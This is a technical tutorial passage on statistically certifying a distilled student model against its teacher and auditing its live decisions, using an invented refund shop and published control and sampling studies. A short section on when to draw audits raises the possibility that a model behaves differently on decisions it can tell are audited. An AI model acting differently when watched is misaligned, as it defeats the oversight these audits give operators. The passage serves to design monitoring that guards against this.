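So about 30,000 comparisons without a single case are enough. In general, $n$ comparisons without a case put the true rate below approximately $3/n$. But a good student with a true rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the ceiling, will still fail this test about 26% of the time. Allowing one case raises the requirement to about 47,400 comparisons, which the shop's 56,000 would cover.

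A student that passes could still wrongly approve 20 refunds of more than $5,000 a day, which is 0.01% of 200,000 daily requests. If the shop can't afford that, it needs a ceiling below 0.01% and a bigger sample, or it should send every large refund to the teacher.

### Which upper bound to use

Each of these tests amounts to calculating an upper bound on the true rate and checking that it lies below the ceiling. The exact binomial version is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After $x$ disagreements in $n$ comparisons, it is the rate $U$ at which a count of $x$ or fewer would have a 5% chance:

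$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}U^k(1-U)^{n-k}=0.05$$

A computer solves this at once. Many dashboards use the Wilson bound instead, which replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve:

$$U_W=\frac{\hat d+\frac{z^2}{2n}+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.645$$

The three bounds compare as follows at 95% confidence.

| Result | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson |
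|---|---|---|---|
| 40 disagreements in 2,000 | 4.74% | 2.60% | 2.58% |
| No grave errors in 30,000 | 0.71% | 0.00999% | 0.00902% |

The choice between Clopper-Pearson and Wilson hardly matters for ordinary disagreements, but it does for grave errors. When no grave errors are observed, the Wilson upper bound reduces to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about $2.706/n$ in a large sample. If the true rate is just above that value, the chance of seeing no cases is about $e^{-2.706}$, so the bound is too low 6.7% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. A shop that relied on it would stop after about 27,100 clean comparisons, nearly 3,000 too early.

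Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for a certificate because its error rate never exceeds 5%. The rate is usually below 5% because counts are whole numbers. Hoeffding's inequality also keeps the error rate within 5%, but it would require about 150 million comparisons for a ceiling of 0.01%.

### How control engineers certify a student

Certification practice is most developed in control engineering, where a neural network imitates a model predictive controller, the slow optimiser described earlier. The formulas above require independent comparisons, but the steps within a run are not independent because each control input affects later states. Engineers therefore count each whole run as one comparison.

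Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues set out the basic procedure in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018). They designed a teacher that keeps the system stable and within its limits even if every control input is off by up to a fixed error bound. Then they trained a network to imitate the teacher and let the network control simulated runs from randomly chosen starting states. At every step they also calculated what the teacher would have done. A run scored 1 if the network's input stayed within the error bound of the teacher's throughout, and 0 otherwise. The teacher's design guarantees that a run with a score of 1 is safe, so the share of such runs is a lower limit on the share of safe ones.

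The network passes if the share of runs that stay within the bound, minus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, reaches the target. If it fails, the engineers add runs to shrink the margin and test again. If it still hasn't passed at the maximum number of runs, they retrain it and start over. In a simulated chemical reactor, 99.87% of 34,980 runs stayed within the bound, enough to certify with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs would do so. The whole process took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

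Repeated testing weakens this procedure, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance and every extra look at the data gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck. It made little difference in the reactor, where about 45 runs failed and a network right at the 99% limit would have failed about 350, but it could matter in a closer case. A team that plans ten looks at its data can allow a 0.5% chance of error at each, which keeps the total within 5%.

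Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe a team that applied the procedure to a real robot arm in 2020. The network worked well in practice, but the team had trouble getting it to pass the test at high probability levels. A good student can fail when the bound is loose and each run gets an all-or-nothing score.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, December 2025) describes a network that controls the motor of an impact wrench, which tightens bolts by hammering up to 40 times a second. The controller has to choose a new motor torque every millisecond. Solving the teacher's optimisation problem took 116 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor, while the network took 0.24. The network has five layers of 50 units and was trained on 1.5 million of the teacher's solutions.

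A test run counted as a success only if the network's outputs stayed within 2% of the teacher's at every step, measured against their full range. Of 35,000 simulated runs, 97.99% succeeded. The Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence was

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\times 35{,}000}}\approx 0.0087$$

which leaves a lower bound of 97.12%, just above the required 97%. An exact binomial bound on the same runs would be about 97.8%, and fewer than 2,000 runs with the same success rate would have been enough to pass.

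Benazet and colleagues drew the starting states from the wrench's feasible range in a simulator. On the real tool, the spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the target of 0.2, probably because the simulator didn't quite match the hardware. The certificate could be valid for the simulated runs and still not cover this error. The hardware trial also didn't test the main safety limit, because resistance was moderate and even the old controller stayed within that limit.

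Statistical certificates also leave exceptions, which matter more in control than in refunds. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, calculate a limit on how much worse a network's plan is than the best plan, measured by the control objective. With high confidence, the limit holds for all but a small share of randomly drawn starting states. But their proof that the system stays near its target needs the limit to hold at every state in the region, so, as they acknowledge, a guarantee with exceptions does not establish stability by itself.

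*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) avoids exceptions by replacing the statistical test with a proof. It bounds how quickly the outputs of the teacher and the student can change between nearby states. If the training examples are close enough together, the student can't stray far from the teacher anywhere between them. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated reactor with four state variables. It is hard to see how it would work for refund requests, because adding "not" to a long message barely changes the text but can reverse the decision. The shop therefore has to rely on sampling.

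### Testing on live traffic

A statistical certificate covers only the kind of traffic the sample came from. A student model at PayPal shows how much this can matter. It sorts requests to a language model into 60 types of task, such as debugging or code review, so that software can send each to the right tool. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployed version agreed with its teacher on 153 of 200 test examples (76.5%).

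Agreement was only 39.0% on 300 human-written examples, even though the student had probably trained on them, which would normally raise agreement. On 40 new software requests, agreement was 62.5%. The second result is weak evidence of a drop on its own, because the 95% interval for 25 matches in 40 is about 46% to 77%, which includes the headline figure. But chance can't explain a fall to 39% on 300 examples. Wu and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to differences in phrasing between those examples and most of the training data.

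Wu and colleagues drew these samples only from public and synthetic examples, not from PayPal's users, so the student's agreement on the requests it now receives could be higher or lower than any of the three figures. They call the results preliminary and plan a larger test.

The refund shop can avoid this gap by running the student silently before release. While the old system still makes the decisions, the student receives a copy of every live request and records what it would have done. Each day, the shop picks 2,000 requests at random, runs the teacher on them and compares its answers with the student's. Using live requests also tests the equipment around the student, which may drop an order record or time out at busy hours, faults that a tidy test file would not reveal.

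The shop must choose the requests individually at random from the whole day. If it took the first 2,000 after breakfast, they might include 300 complaints about one late delivery van. The shop would learn little more from those than from a single complaint, but the binomial calculation would count them as 300 independent pieces of evidence.

Although 2,105 comparisons take little more than a day, the shop should spread its test over several weeks. A Monday sample contains no weekend requests, and a week in early September misses the end of the month. Four weeks at 2,000 a day give the 56,000 comparisons in the certificate, enough for both ceilings. The 95% confidence applies only to September's traffic, and October's may differ.

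Before release, the shop can at least estimate how much a change in traffic would hurt. Karg and colleagues retested one of their kite networks after changing the probability distributions of the starting position and wind conditions. In three sets of 1,388 flights, the network broke the height limit once, once and three times, so it would have passed each time. The shop can run a similar test without running the teacher again by giving some kinds of request more weight in its existing sample.

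Like a replay of old requests, silent running can't show how customers would react to the student's decisions. In a longer conversation, the student also never gets to ask its own questions and deal with the answers. A cautious shop would therefore first let the student decide a small random share of requests while the old system handles the rest.

### Separate certificates for slices

The 2% average disagreement rate in the shop's certificate could hide much worse performance on some requests, such as those about the cancelled events from earlier, where the student disagrees with the teacher 11.5% of the time. At 5% of requests, these would account for 2,800 of the 56,000 in the sample and 322 of the 1,120 disagreements.

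The shop could certify the student for ordinary purchases only and send event requests to the teacher. Those requests would take up 10,000 of the 40,000 decisions the teacher can make each day. This would also protect the ceiling from a change in the mix, since event requests would no longer count towards the student's rate. But if event requests grew to 20% of the traffic, they would use up the teacher's capacity.

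Certifying more slices separately raises the chance that the student passes at least one it should fail. If the shop tests ten slices at 95% confidence, and the student's true rate is 3% in all of them, the chance that at least one passes can reach $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$. The standard remedy is to divide the allowed error by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% per slice. The shop then needs about 3,800 comparisons in each slice instead of 2,100 to keep the same 90% chance of passing a student whose true rate is 2%. A slice that makes up 1% of the traffic would supply only 560 of the 56,000 comparisons, so the shop would have to sample it more heavily.

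The same correction applies when a certificate sets limits on several measures. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, 2025) tested controllers on two measures: how far they broke the system's limits and how many steps the calculation took. They divide the allowed error by the number of controllers times the number of measures. They warn that the guarantee still covers each measure separately. If each kind of failure can occur in 2% of runs, up to 4% of runs could have one or the other.

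### Testing many candidates

Developers rarely train just one student. Suppose a developer trains 20 that all have a true disagreement rate of 2%, and tests each on its own sample of 2,105 requests. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 1.4%, and the developer will be tempted to put that figure in the certificate. If all 20 have a true rate of 3%, which should fail them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Testing them all on the same sample makes their sampling errors more alike, which usually reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

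Wu and colleagues tested five versions of their task-routing student on 200 examples. The best version matched the teacher on 155 and the deployed version on 153. A gap of two examples is far too small to show which is better, and the highest of several scores is likely to overstate agreement with the teacher slightly.

Karg and colleagues developed a correction for this situation. If a test allows at most $r-1$ failures in $N$ runs, and $M$ candidates take it, all the resulting certificates hold together with confidence $1-\delta$ provided that

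$$\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{N}{k}\epsilon^k(1-\epsilon)^{N-k}\le\frac{\delta}{M}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest failure rate the certificate allows. This is the binomial calculation from before, with the allowed error divided among the candidates. Their four kite networks had imitated teachers with safety margins of 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres above the height limit. They allowed a 2% failure rate and set $\delta$ at one in a million, which led to 1,388 flights and at most three failures. The networks failed 728, 8, 3 and 1 times. Two therefore passed, and Karg and colleagues preferred the one with the 4-metre margin because it pulled harder.

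Gonzalez Arango and colleagues see no compelling reason to prefer this method to the earlier one, because every candidate needs its own training set of teacher solutions, which take a lot of computation to produce. That objection is weaker for the refund shop because its candidates all imitate the same teacher, so one set of teacher decisions can be used to train and test them all.

The correction also requires relatively few extra comparisons. For 20 candidates, the shop allows an error of 0.25% each and needs about 4,300 comparisons instead of 2,100. For 20 candidates on ten slices, or 200 tests, it needs about 6,000 comparisons per slice.

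Alternatively, the shop can pick the best candidate on one sample, then test only that candidate on a fresh sample at the ordinary 95% confidence level. This takes about as much work as correcting for 20 candidates. Because the fresh sample played no part in the selection, it also gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen candidate's disagreement rate. The method works even when nobody counted the candidates, which is common after months of small adjustments.

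A student that is retrained after failing counts as another candidate in any correction for the number of candidates tested. But if the developers trained it on the disagreements from the failed test, it may have learned the right answers to those particular requests, which the correction can't fix. The retest needs a new sample that neither the developers nor the student has seen.

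## Choosing which live decisions the teacher re-checks

In an invented example, a shop's released student decides 200,000 refund requests a day, and the shop can re-check 2,000 of them with the teacher. The simplest design audits each decision independently with a probability of 1%. The number of audits then varies a little, falling between about 1,910 and 2,090 on 95% of days. If the shop wants exactly 2,000, it can draw that many at random from the day's log at midnight.

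The share of disagreements in such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the day's traffic, meaning that it is right on average over all the samples the shop could have drawn. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.31\text{ percentage points}$$

Uniform sampling needs no theory about where the student goes wrong, so any cleverer design has to beat it.

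### Draw after the decision, from a complete log

The draw should come after the student has decided. If the software marks a request for audit beforehand, the mark may change how the student handles it. Marked requests might go to a quieter server with a longer time limit, and timing can matter, as it did for the kite controller that failed more often after a 65-millisecond delay. The mark might also end up in the text the student reads, and a trained model can respond to such a cue. The 2,000 audited decisions could then differ from the other 198,000. If the draw comes afterwards, the decision is already in the log and can't depend on it.

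The draw also has to be unpredictable from the student's inputs. Auditing every order whose number ends in 00 would select the intended 1%, but the order number is one of those inputs, so the student could behave differently on audited orders.

A late draw also lets the audit probability depend on the student's decision. For example, the shop can check approvals more often than referrals. The probability can't depend on the teacher's decision, because the shop has to set it before the comparison.

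The shop's comparison rule already requires the teacher to use the same information as the student. Suppose the student refuses a refund at ten in the morning because the parcel hasn't come back, and the parcel arrives at noon. If the teacher uses that evening's order record, it approves the refund, and the shop records a disagreement caused only by the parcel's arrival. The log therefore has to store a copy of every input the student received: the message, any photographs, the order record, the refund policy and the earlier turns of the conversation. It should also record the student's version, its decision and the audit probability.

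The shop needs this for all 200,000 decisions, since any of them may be drawn. If the logging software drops records at busy hours, those decisions have an audit probability of zero, regardless of the planned probability. The same is true of long conversations if the teacher times out on them and the shop leaves them out without reporting it.

### Dividing the traffic into groups

In stratified sampling, the shop divides the traffic into groups, called strata, samples each one separately, and combines the results according to each group's share of the traffic:

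$$\hat d=\sum_h W_h\,\hat d_h,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{d_h(1-d_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of traffic in group $h$, $d_h$ is the group's true disagreement rate, $\hat d_h$ is its measured disagreement rate, and $n_h$ is the number of audits in the group.

Suppose the student is confident on 90% of requests, where it disagrees with the teacher 1% of the time, and unsure on the other 10%, where it disagrees 11% of the time. The overall disagreement rate is still 2%. The shop can split its 2,000 audits between the two groups however it likes.

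| Audits of confident decisions | Audits of unsure decisions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 200 | 0.31 |
| 1,480 | 520 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.41 |

The second row shows the best possible split, called Neyman allocation, which makes $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sqrt{d_h(1-d_h)}$. An unsure decision is eleven times as likely to be a disagreement, but because of the square root it gets only about three times the audit probability.

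The gain is modest, since uniform sampling would need about 2,680 audits to match the best split. A sharper confidence score would increase the gain. If the shop could pick out 5% of requests with a disagreement rate of 30.5%, and the rest had a rate of 0.5%, the best split would have a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. Uniform sampling would need about 4,840 audits to match that.

If the shop audited only the unsure decisions, where the teacher finds the most to correct, it would miss the other 90% of requests, which contain 1,800 of the day's 4,000 disagreements. If the disagreement rate among those confident decisions rose from 1% to 3%, the overall rate would reach 3.8%, well past the certificate's limit, but the audit would still report the 11% rate among unsure decisions.

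Confident errors are common enough to worry about. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems in which a lightweight model filters documents and a larger one handles the doubtful cases. Across ten document collections, the small language models tended to be overconfident, and how well confidence predicted agreement with the larger model varied by collection. Confidence scores can help decide which decisions the teacher re-checks more often, but the teacher still needs to sample some of the high-confidence ones.

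### Minimum quotas for small slices

Uniform sampling also yields too few comparisons on small slices. Suppose 1% of the shop's requests, or 2,000 a day, are in Portuguese. The teacher re-checks about 20 of them. At a disagreement rate of 2%, the sample will contain no disagreements on two days in three. If the rate triples to 6%, that will still happen on 29% of days. Collecting the 2,105 comparisons that the certification test required would take 15 weeks.

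The remedy is a minimum quota of 200 Portuguese audits a day. The shop then has its 2,105 comparisons in eleven days, and a jump from 2% to 6% raises the average daily count from 4 to 12. The remaining 1,800 audits cover the other 99% of requests, so the standard error of the overall rate increases only from 0.31 to 0.33 points.

But ten slices of this size with 200 audits each would use the whole budget, leaving none for the other 90% of the traffic. With 100 audits each, the overall standard error would be 0.40 points. The shop should therefore set quotas only for slices where it would act on the result, such as those with their own certificates.

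### Weighting each audit by its probability

If audit probabilities differ between decisions, the raw share of disagreements in the sample is a biased estimate of the overall rate. Under the best split above, the shop finds about 15 disagreements among 1,480 confident decisions and 57 among 520 unsure ones, for a raw share of 72 in 2,000, or 3.6%. If the shop doesn't account for how it drew the sample, it might suspend a student that is well within its limit.

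Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Let $d_i$ be 1 if student and teacher disagree on decision $i$ and 0 if they agree, let $\pi_i$ be its audit probability, and let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the shop audits it and 0 if not. The estimate for $N$ decisions is

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\xi_i\,d_i}{\pi_i}$$

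Since $\xi_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the average value of $\xi_i/\pi_i$ is 1, so the expected value of the whole sum is the true disagreement rate. The shop audits each confident decision with probability 0.82%, so each disagreement it finds among them counts as about 122, while each one among the unsure decisions counts as about 38. The 15 confident and 57 unsure disagreements then represent about 1,800 and 2,200, which brings the estimate back to 2%. Christiano's rule of multiplying the errors found by $1/x$ is the same formula with every $\pi_i$ equal to $x$.

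The best audit probabilities also depend on what the shop wants to estimate. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes three AI readers that judged whether administrative texts concerned research. All three agreed on 77% of the texts, but those texts accounted for 91% of the money. If the shop wants to estimate how much money is in dispute, it should audit each decision with a probability proportional to the dollar amount times the square root of the chance of disagreement. A confident $400 decision would then be about six times as likely to be audited as an unsure $20 one.

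### Active statistical inference

Strata are a crude way to use what the shop knows about its requests. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, replace them with a prediction for each individual case. They start with a model that predicts the unknown quantity, which for the shop would be the chance $f(x)$ that student and teacher disagree on request $x$. It could train such a model on past audits. A second score, $u(x)$, estimates how far off that prediction is likely to be. The shop then sets each audit probability $\pi(x)$ in proportion to $u(x)$, scaled so that the expected number of audits meets the budget, and makes the draws. The final estimate uses the predictions for all $n$ requests and corrects them with the audits:

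$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)+\bigl(d_i-f(x_i)\bigr)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\right)$$

The predicted disagreement rates for the shop's two groups are 1% and 11%, so the first term is the expected 4,000 disagreements. Suppose the teacher then finds 20 disagreements among the 1,480 confident decisions, about 5 more than predicted. Each extra one counts as 122 disagreements in the total, so the total rises by about 630 and the estimated disagreement rate rises from 2% to 2.3%.

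Because $\xi_i/\pi(x_i)$ averages 1, the predictions cancel out on average. A bad prediction model makes the estimate noisier, but doesn't bias it. The variance shows by how much:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(d)+\mathbb{E}\left[(d-f(x))^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi(x)}-1\right)\right]\right)$$

Only the second term depends on the audit probabilities. If $e(x)^2$ is the average squared error of the prediction on requests like $x$, raising $\pi(x)$ slightly reduces the variance at a rate of $e(x)^2/\pi(x)^2$. At the best allocation, this rate is the same for every kind of request, because otherwise the shop could reduce the variance by moving audits from one kind to another. So $\pi(x)$ should be proportional to $e(x)$. With two groups and accurate predictions, this is Neyman allocation again.

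Zrnic and Candès tested the method on data where they knew all the answers. They compared it with a classical random sample that uses no predictions, and with uniform sampling that uses the same predictions but picks whom to ask at random. The table shows how many fewer answers their method needed for equally narrow 90% intervals.

| Quantity estimated | Saving over a classical sample | Saving over uniform sampling with predictions |
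|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

The refund shop could match 2,000 uniform audits with about 1,490, a saving of about a quarter rather than 80%. In the survey, a person's political affiliation and other background are good predictors of whether they approve of a candidate, so the predictions remove much of the variance. Disagreement between a good student and its teacher is rare and hard to predict. Knowing whether a request belongs to the 1% group or the 11% group reduces the variance by less than 5%, and nearly all the shop's gain comes from choosing where to audit.

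The method can also do worse than uniform sampling. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey's prediction model on only ten answers, choosing whom to ask gave wider intervals. When they retrained the model after every hundred new answers, the method needed about 30% fewer answers than uniform sampling for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. The audit probability for each case can depend on everything learned from earlier cases, but not on that case's own answer.

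### Misleading confidence and the need for a floor

A score that is low where the errors are large is dangerous because of the $1/\pi(x)$ in the variance formula. The shop rarely audits those requests, so each disagreement it finds there has an enormous weight.

Suppose the shop trusts the student's confidence so much that it audits confident decisions with a probability of only 0.01%, or 18 a day. On five days out of six, none of the 18 is a disagreement, and the estimate is about 1.1%. On most of the remaining days there is one disagreement. Because it represents 10,000 decisions, it adds 5 percentage points and pushes the estimate past 6%. The average over many days is still 2%, but no single day's estimate is useful. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) gives the same warning about small audit probabilities in a different statistical problem. At a probability of zero the method fails, because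 no weight can represent decisions that the shop never checks.

Zrnic and Candès deal with this by mixing in some uniform sampling:

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(x)=(1-\tau)\,\pi(x)+\tau\,\frac{n_b}{n}$$

where $n_b$ is the audit budget and $\tau$ a number between 0 and 1. If the shop sets $\tau$ to 0.5, their default when the model learns as it goes, every decision has at least a 0.5% chance of an audit and no weight exceeds 200. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture for auditing labels in groups.

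Choosing $\tau$ by habit guarantees nothing, however, and Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, look for the best mixture instead. They define a path from the score-based probabilities to uniform ones that keeps the budget constant, and recommend a geometric one:

$$\pi^{(\rho)}(x)\propto\pi(x)^{1-\rho}\left(\frac{n_b}{n}\right)^{\rho}$$

At $\rho=0$ the scores alone set the probabilities, and at $\rho=1$ sampling is uniform. The method estimates the size of the prediction errors from an initial batch of fully labelled cases, which counts towards the budget, then picks the $\rho$ with the lowest estimated variance. Since the error estimates may be wrong, it minimises the variance for the worst errors within a set allowance. When the estimates are poor, the allowance should be large and the sampling close to uniform.

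Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, which labelled texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation and output a confidence score for each label. Ordinary active sampling made the audit probability proportional to one minus that confidence, so a text labelled with 99% confidence was one-fiftieth as likely to be audited as one labelled with 50%. Active sampling often produced wide intervals because GPT-4o was overconfident. Robust sampling did essentially no worse than uniform or active sampling on all three tasks, and sometimes did much better.

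They prove that the robust version has no more variance than uniform sampling, but the proof is for large samples and assumes the method finds the best $\rho$. They also say that a badly chosen allowance can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it. The geometric path leaves a probability of zero at zero until $\rho$ reaches 1, so the shop still has to set its own probability floor.

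A plan for the refund desk might look like this, where each decision belongs to the first group that fits it:

| Group | Decisions a day | Audits | Audit probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals above $5,000 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 1 |
| Requests in Portuguese | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 10 |
| Others, student unsure | 19,780 | 420 | 2.1% | 47 |
| Others, student confident | 178,020 | 1,180 | 0.66% | 151 |

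Re-checking the decisions in the first row catches every grave error, because the shop defined a grave error as an approval above $5,000 that the teacher refuses. The shop can also prevent the loss by holding the payment until the teacher answers. Even with the two special groups, the overall standard error is about 0.30 points, slightly less than under uniform sampling.

To show that the student's disagreement rate is below 3%, the shop needs a reliable upper bound as well as a low standard error. The intervals in both active-inference papers rely on a normal approximation, which can fail when a few heavily weighted disagreements dominate the estimate. It is safer to calculate an exact upper bound for each group, weight each bound by the group's share of traffic, and add them. With 15 disagreements in 1,480 confident decisions and 57 in 520 unsure ones, this gives 2.9% at 95% confidence.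 The exact bound for 40 disagreements in 2,000 uniform audits was 2.6%, so uniform sampling with an exact bound does better than the optimal split for a single day's limit. Repeated checks on weighted samples need the sequential tests described later.

### What cascade guarantees cover

Companies that process large collections of text with language models have a similar problem, and some of their methods come with strong guarantees. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every item and gives a confidence score, and an expensive model redoes the items that score below a threshold. The hard part is choosing a threshold that saves money without losing too much agreement with the expensive model.

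Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, present a method called BARGAIN for this. The user names a target $T$, such as 90% agreement, and an allowed chance of failure $\delta$, such as 10%. For a collection of $n$ records, BARGAIN guarantees that

$$P\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i=O(x_i)\}\ge T\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the cascade's final answer and $O(x_i)$ the expensive model's. The records are fixed, and the probability refers only to the random choice of which ones the expensive model checks. If a user ran the method many times on the same collection, at most one run in ten would miss the target. The guarantee holds for any collection size and even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores reduce the savings.

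BARGAIN starts at the highest threshold and checks random records above it until a statistical test confirms that the two models agree on enough of them. It then moves to the next lower threshold, and stops when further checks no longer look worthwhile. On four text collections of about 1,000 records each, with GPT-4o-mini as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the expensive one, the basic version avoided 42% to 48% of the expensive calls on three collections and none on the fourth, a set of film scripts. An earlier method, SUPG, avoided 1.5% to 24%.

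A related experiment shows that uniform samples can include too few rare cases. In a collection of 50,000 images, only 0.1% belonged to the class the user wanted. With 400 checks allowed, a uniform sample contains 0.4 such images on average. The version of BARGAIN that sampled uniformly found 1% of them while meeting its precision target, and the version that concentrated on high-scoring images found them all.

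Zeighami and colleagues also tested the methods with badly wrong scores. They ranked images by score and relabelled 100 consecutive ones as members of the wanted class, sometimes at the very bottom of the ranking. SUPG, whose guarantee relies on a normal approximation, missed its target in more than 75% of runs in some of these tests, although the allowed failure rate was 10%. The uniform version of BARGAIN met the target throughout. Hou and colleagues later found that BARGAIN's guarantee also held on their ten collections, with targets met in at least 95% of runs, but it sent more documents to the expensive model than a less conservative system did.

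The refund desk could use a cascade. If the teacher decided the 20,000 unsure requests each day, which is within its capacity of 40,000, the overall disagreement rate would fall from 2% to about 0.9%. But BARGAIN's sampling can't replace an audit. It can skip records below the threshold because the expensive model will answer them anyway, whereas the shop's student decides everything in its scope without the teacher.

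A fixed collection also makes the task much easier, because all the records exist before sampling begins and the method draws its checks from the same records that the guarantee covers. If a threshold looks doubtful, the method can check more records. Like the September certificate, a threshold set on Monday's requests is guaranteed only for that traffic. If storms cancel a summer of concerts on Tuesday, the student may be confidently wrong about the new requests, and its wrong answers will pass the old threshold.

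Methods for streams are designed to close this gap. *NOMAD* (2025) describes a system that chooses among models with different compute needs for each event in a stream. In a simulation of 10,000 events with a sudden change halfway through, the system kept choosing models based on the old mix of events until it detected the change and retrained on the latest 1,000. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) points out that early batches supply few answers from the compute-heavy model to learn from, and fits a smooth curve so that each answer adds information about the whole range of scores.

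*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to the audit problem. Its method pairs a slow reasoning model with a fast one that skips the reasoning, and limits the loss relative to the slow model at every point in the stream. The developers say it can also handle data that change over time. Such a method has to keep sending live cases to the slow model, so it can't provide a one-time guarantee at release that makes further checking unnecessary.

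### When many decisions count as one

The formulas so far apply to independent decisions, and Zrnic and Candès also assume independence. But decisions often come in clusters. One customer may send five nearly identical requests, and a student that gets the first step of a conversation wrong will probably get the next few wrong too.

Suppose the shop audits clusters of $m$ decisions, and the correlation between any two disagreements in a cluster is $r$. The variance of a cluster's total contains $m$ terms for the individual decisions and $m(m-1)$ terms for the pairs, each of them $r$ times as large. Compared with independent decisions, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$, which survey statisticians call the design effect. The effective sample size is therefore

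$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If the shop audits 200 complete ten-step conversations, it has 2,000 comparisons. With a correlation of 0.3 between comparisons in the same conversation, they give only as much precision as about 540 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.60 points instead of 0.31.

Auditing one random step from each of 2,000 conversations avoids most of this loss with the same number of teacher decisions. Each step in a ten-step conversation is then one-fifth as likely to be chosen as a step in a two-step conversation, so the shop must weight each comparison by the conversation's length. The shop still needs some complete conversations to compare outcomes, and should count each as one observation, as control engineers do with whole runs.

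Drawing single decisions at random from the whole day mostly solves the problem for that day's rate, because two requests from the same customer will rarely both be drawn, but it doesn't solve it for conclusions about the student in general. Suppose a reseller submits 10,000 requests about one faulty lamp, and the models disagree on all of them. About 100 will appear among the 2,000 audits, and the day's rate will rise by almost 5 points. That rate is correct for the day's traffic, but the 100 disagreements are little more than one piece of evidence about the student. The log should therefore record which customer, product and conversation each decision belongs to, so that the shop can calculate its ranges from whole clusters.

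## Raising and lowering the checking rate

So far the refund shop has checked a fixed 1% of its requests, or 2,000 of 200,000 a day (all the shop's figures are invented). It could instead check fewer requests while the student performs well and more when it doesn't. This saves teacher runs, but a lower rate lengthens the detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alarm.

Suppose a fault makes the student mishandle one kind of request. If the shop audits each decision with probability $f$, the first faulty decision it audits will be, on average, number $1/f$, which is the 100th at a 1% rate and the 1,000th at 0.1%. If the fault affects 200 requests a day, that takes half a day at the higher rate and five days at the lower one. Noticing the fault takes longer, because one disagreement hardly stands out when the desk normally finds 40 a day.

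### Dodge's plan

Factories faced this trade-off long before machine learning. In 1943 Harold Dodge, who worked in the Bell Telephone system, published a plan for inspecting goods as they leave a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out in two steps. Applied to a student and teacher, they are:

1. Send every decision to the teacher until $i$ decisions in a row agree.
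2. Then check each decision with probability $f$. At the first disagreement, go back to step 1.

Whenever the two models disagree, the teacher's decision replaces the student's. The plan therefore corrects decisions as well as monitoring them.

The average share of decisions checked follows from the average length of each step. Let $p$ be the disagreement rate and $q=1-p$, and let $E_i$ be the average number of checks before $i$ agreements in a row. The teacher first needs $i-1$ in a row, then makes one more check, and with probability $p$ that check is a disagreement and the count starts again. So $E_i=E_{i-1}+1+pE_i$, or $E_i=(E_{i-1}+1)/q$. Starting from $E_0=0$, this gives the average length of step 1:

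$$u=\frac{1-q^i}{p\,q^i}$$

In step 2, each decision has a probability $fp$ of being both audited and a disagreement, so the step lasts $v=1/(fp)$ decisions on average, and the teacher checks $fv$ of them. The average fraction checked is

$$F=\frac{u+fv}{u+v}=\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

and the share of all decisions left with an uncorrected disagreement is $p(1-F)$. With $f=5\%$ and $i=100$, the results are:

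| Disagreement rate | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Share checked | Disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 173 | 2,000 | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2% | 327 | 1,000 | 28.4% | 1.43% |
| 2.5% | 463 | 800 | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 3,358 | 400 | 89.9% | 0.51% |

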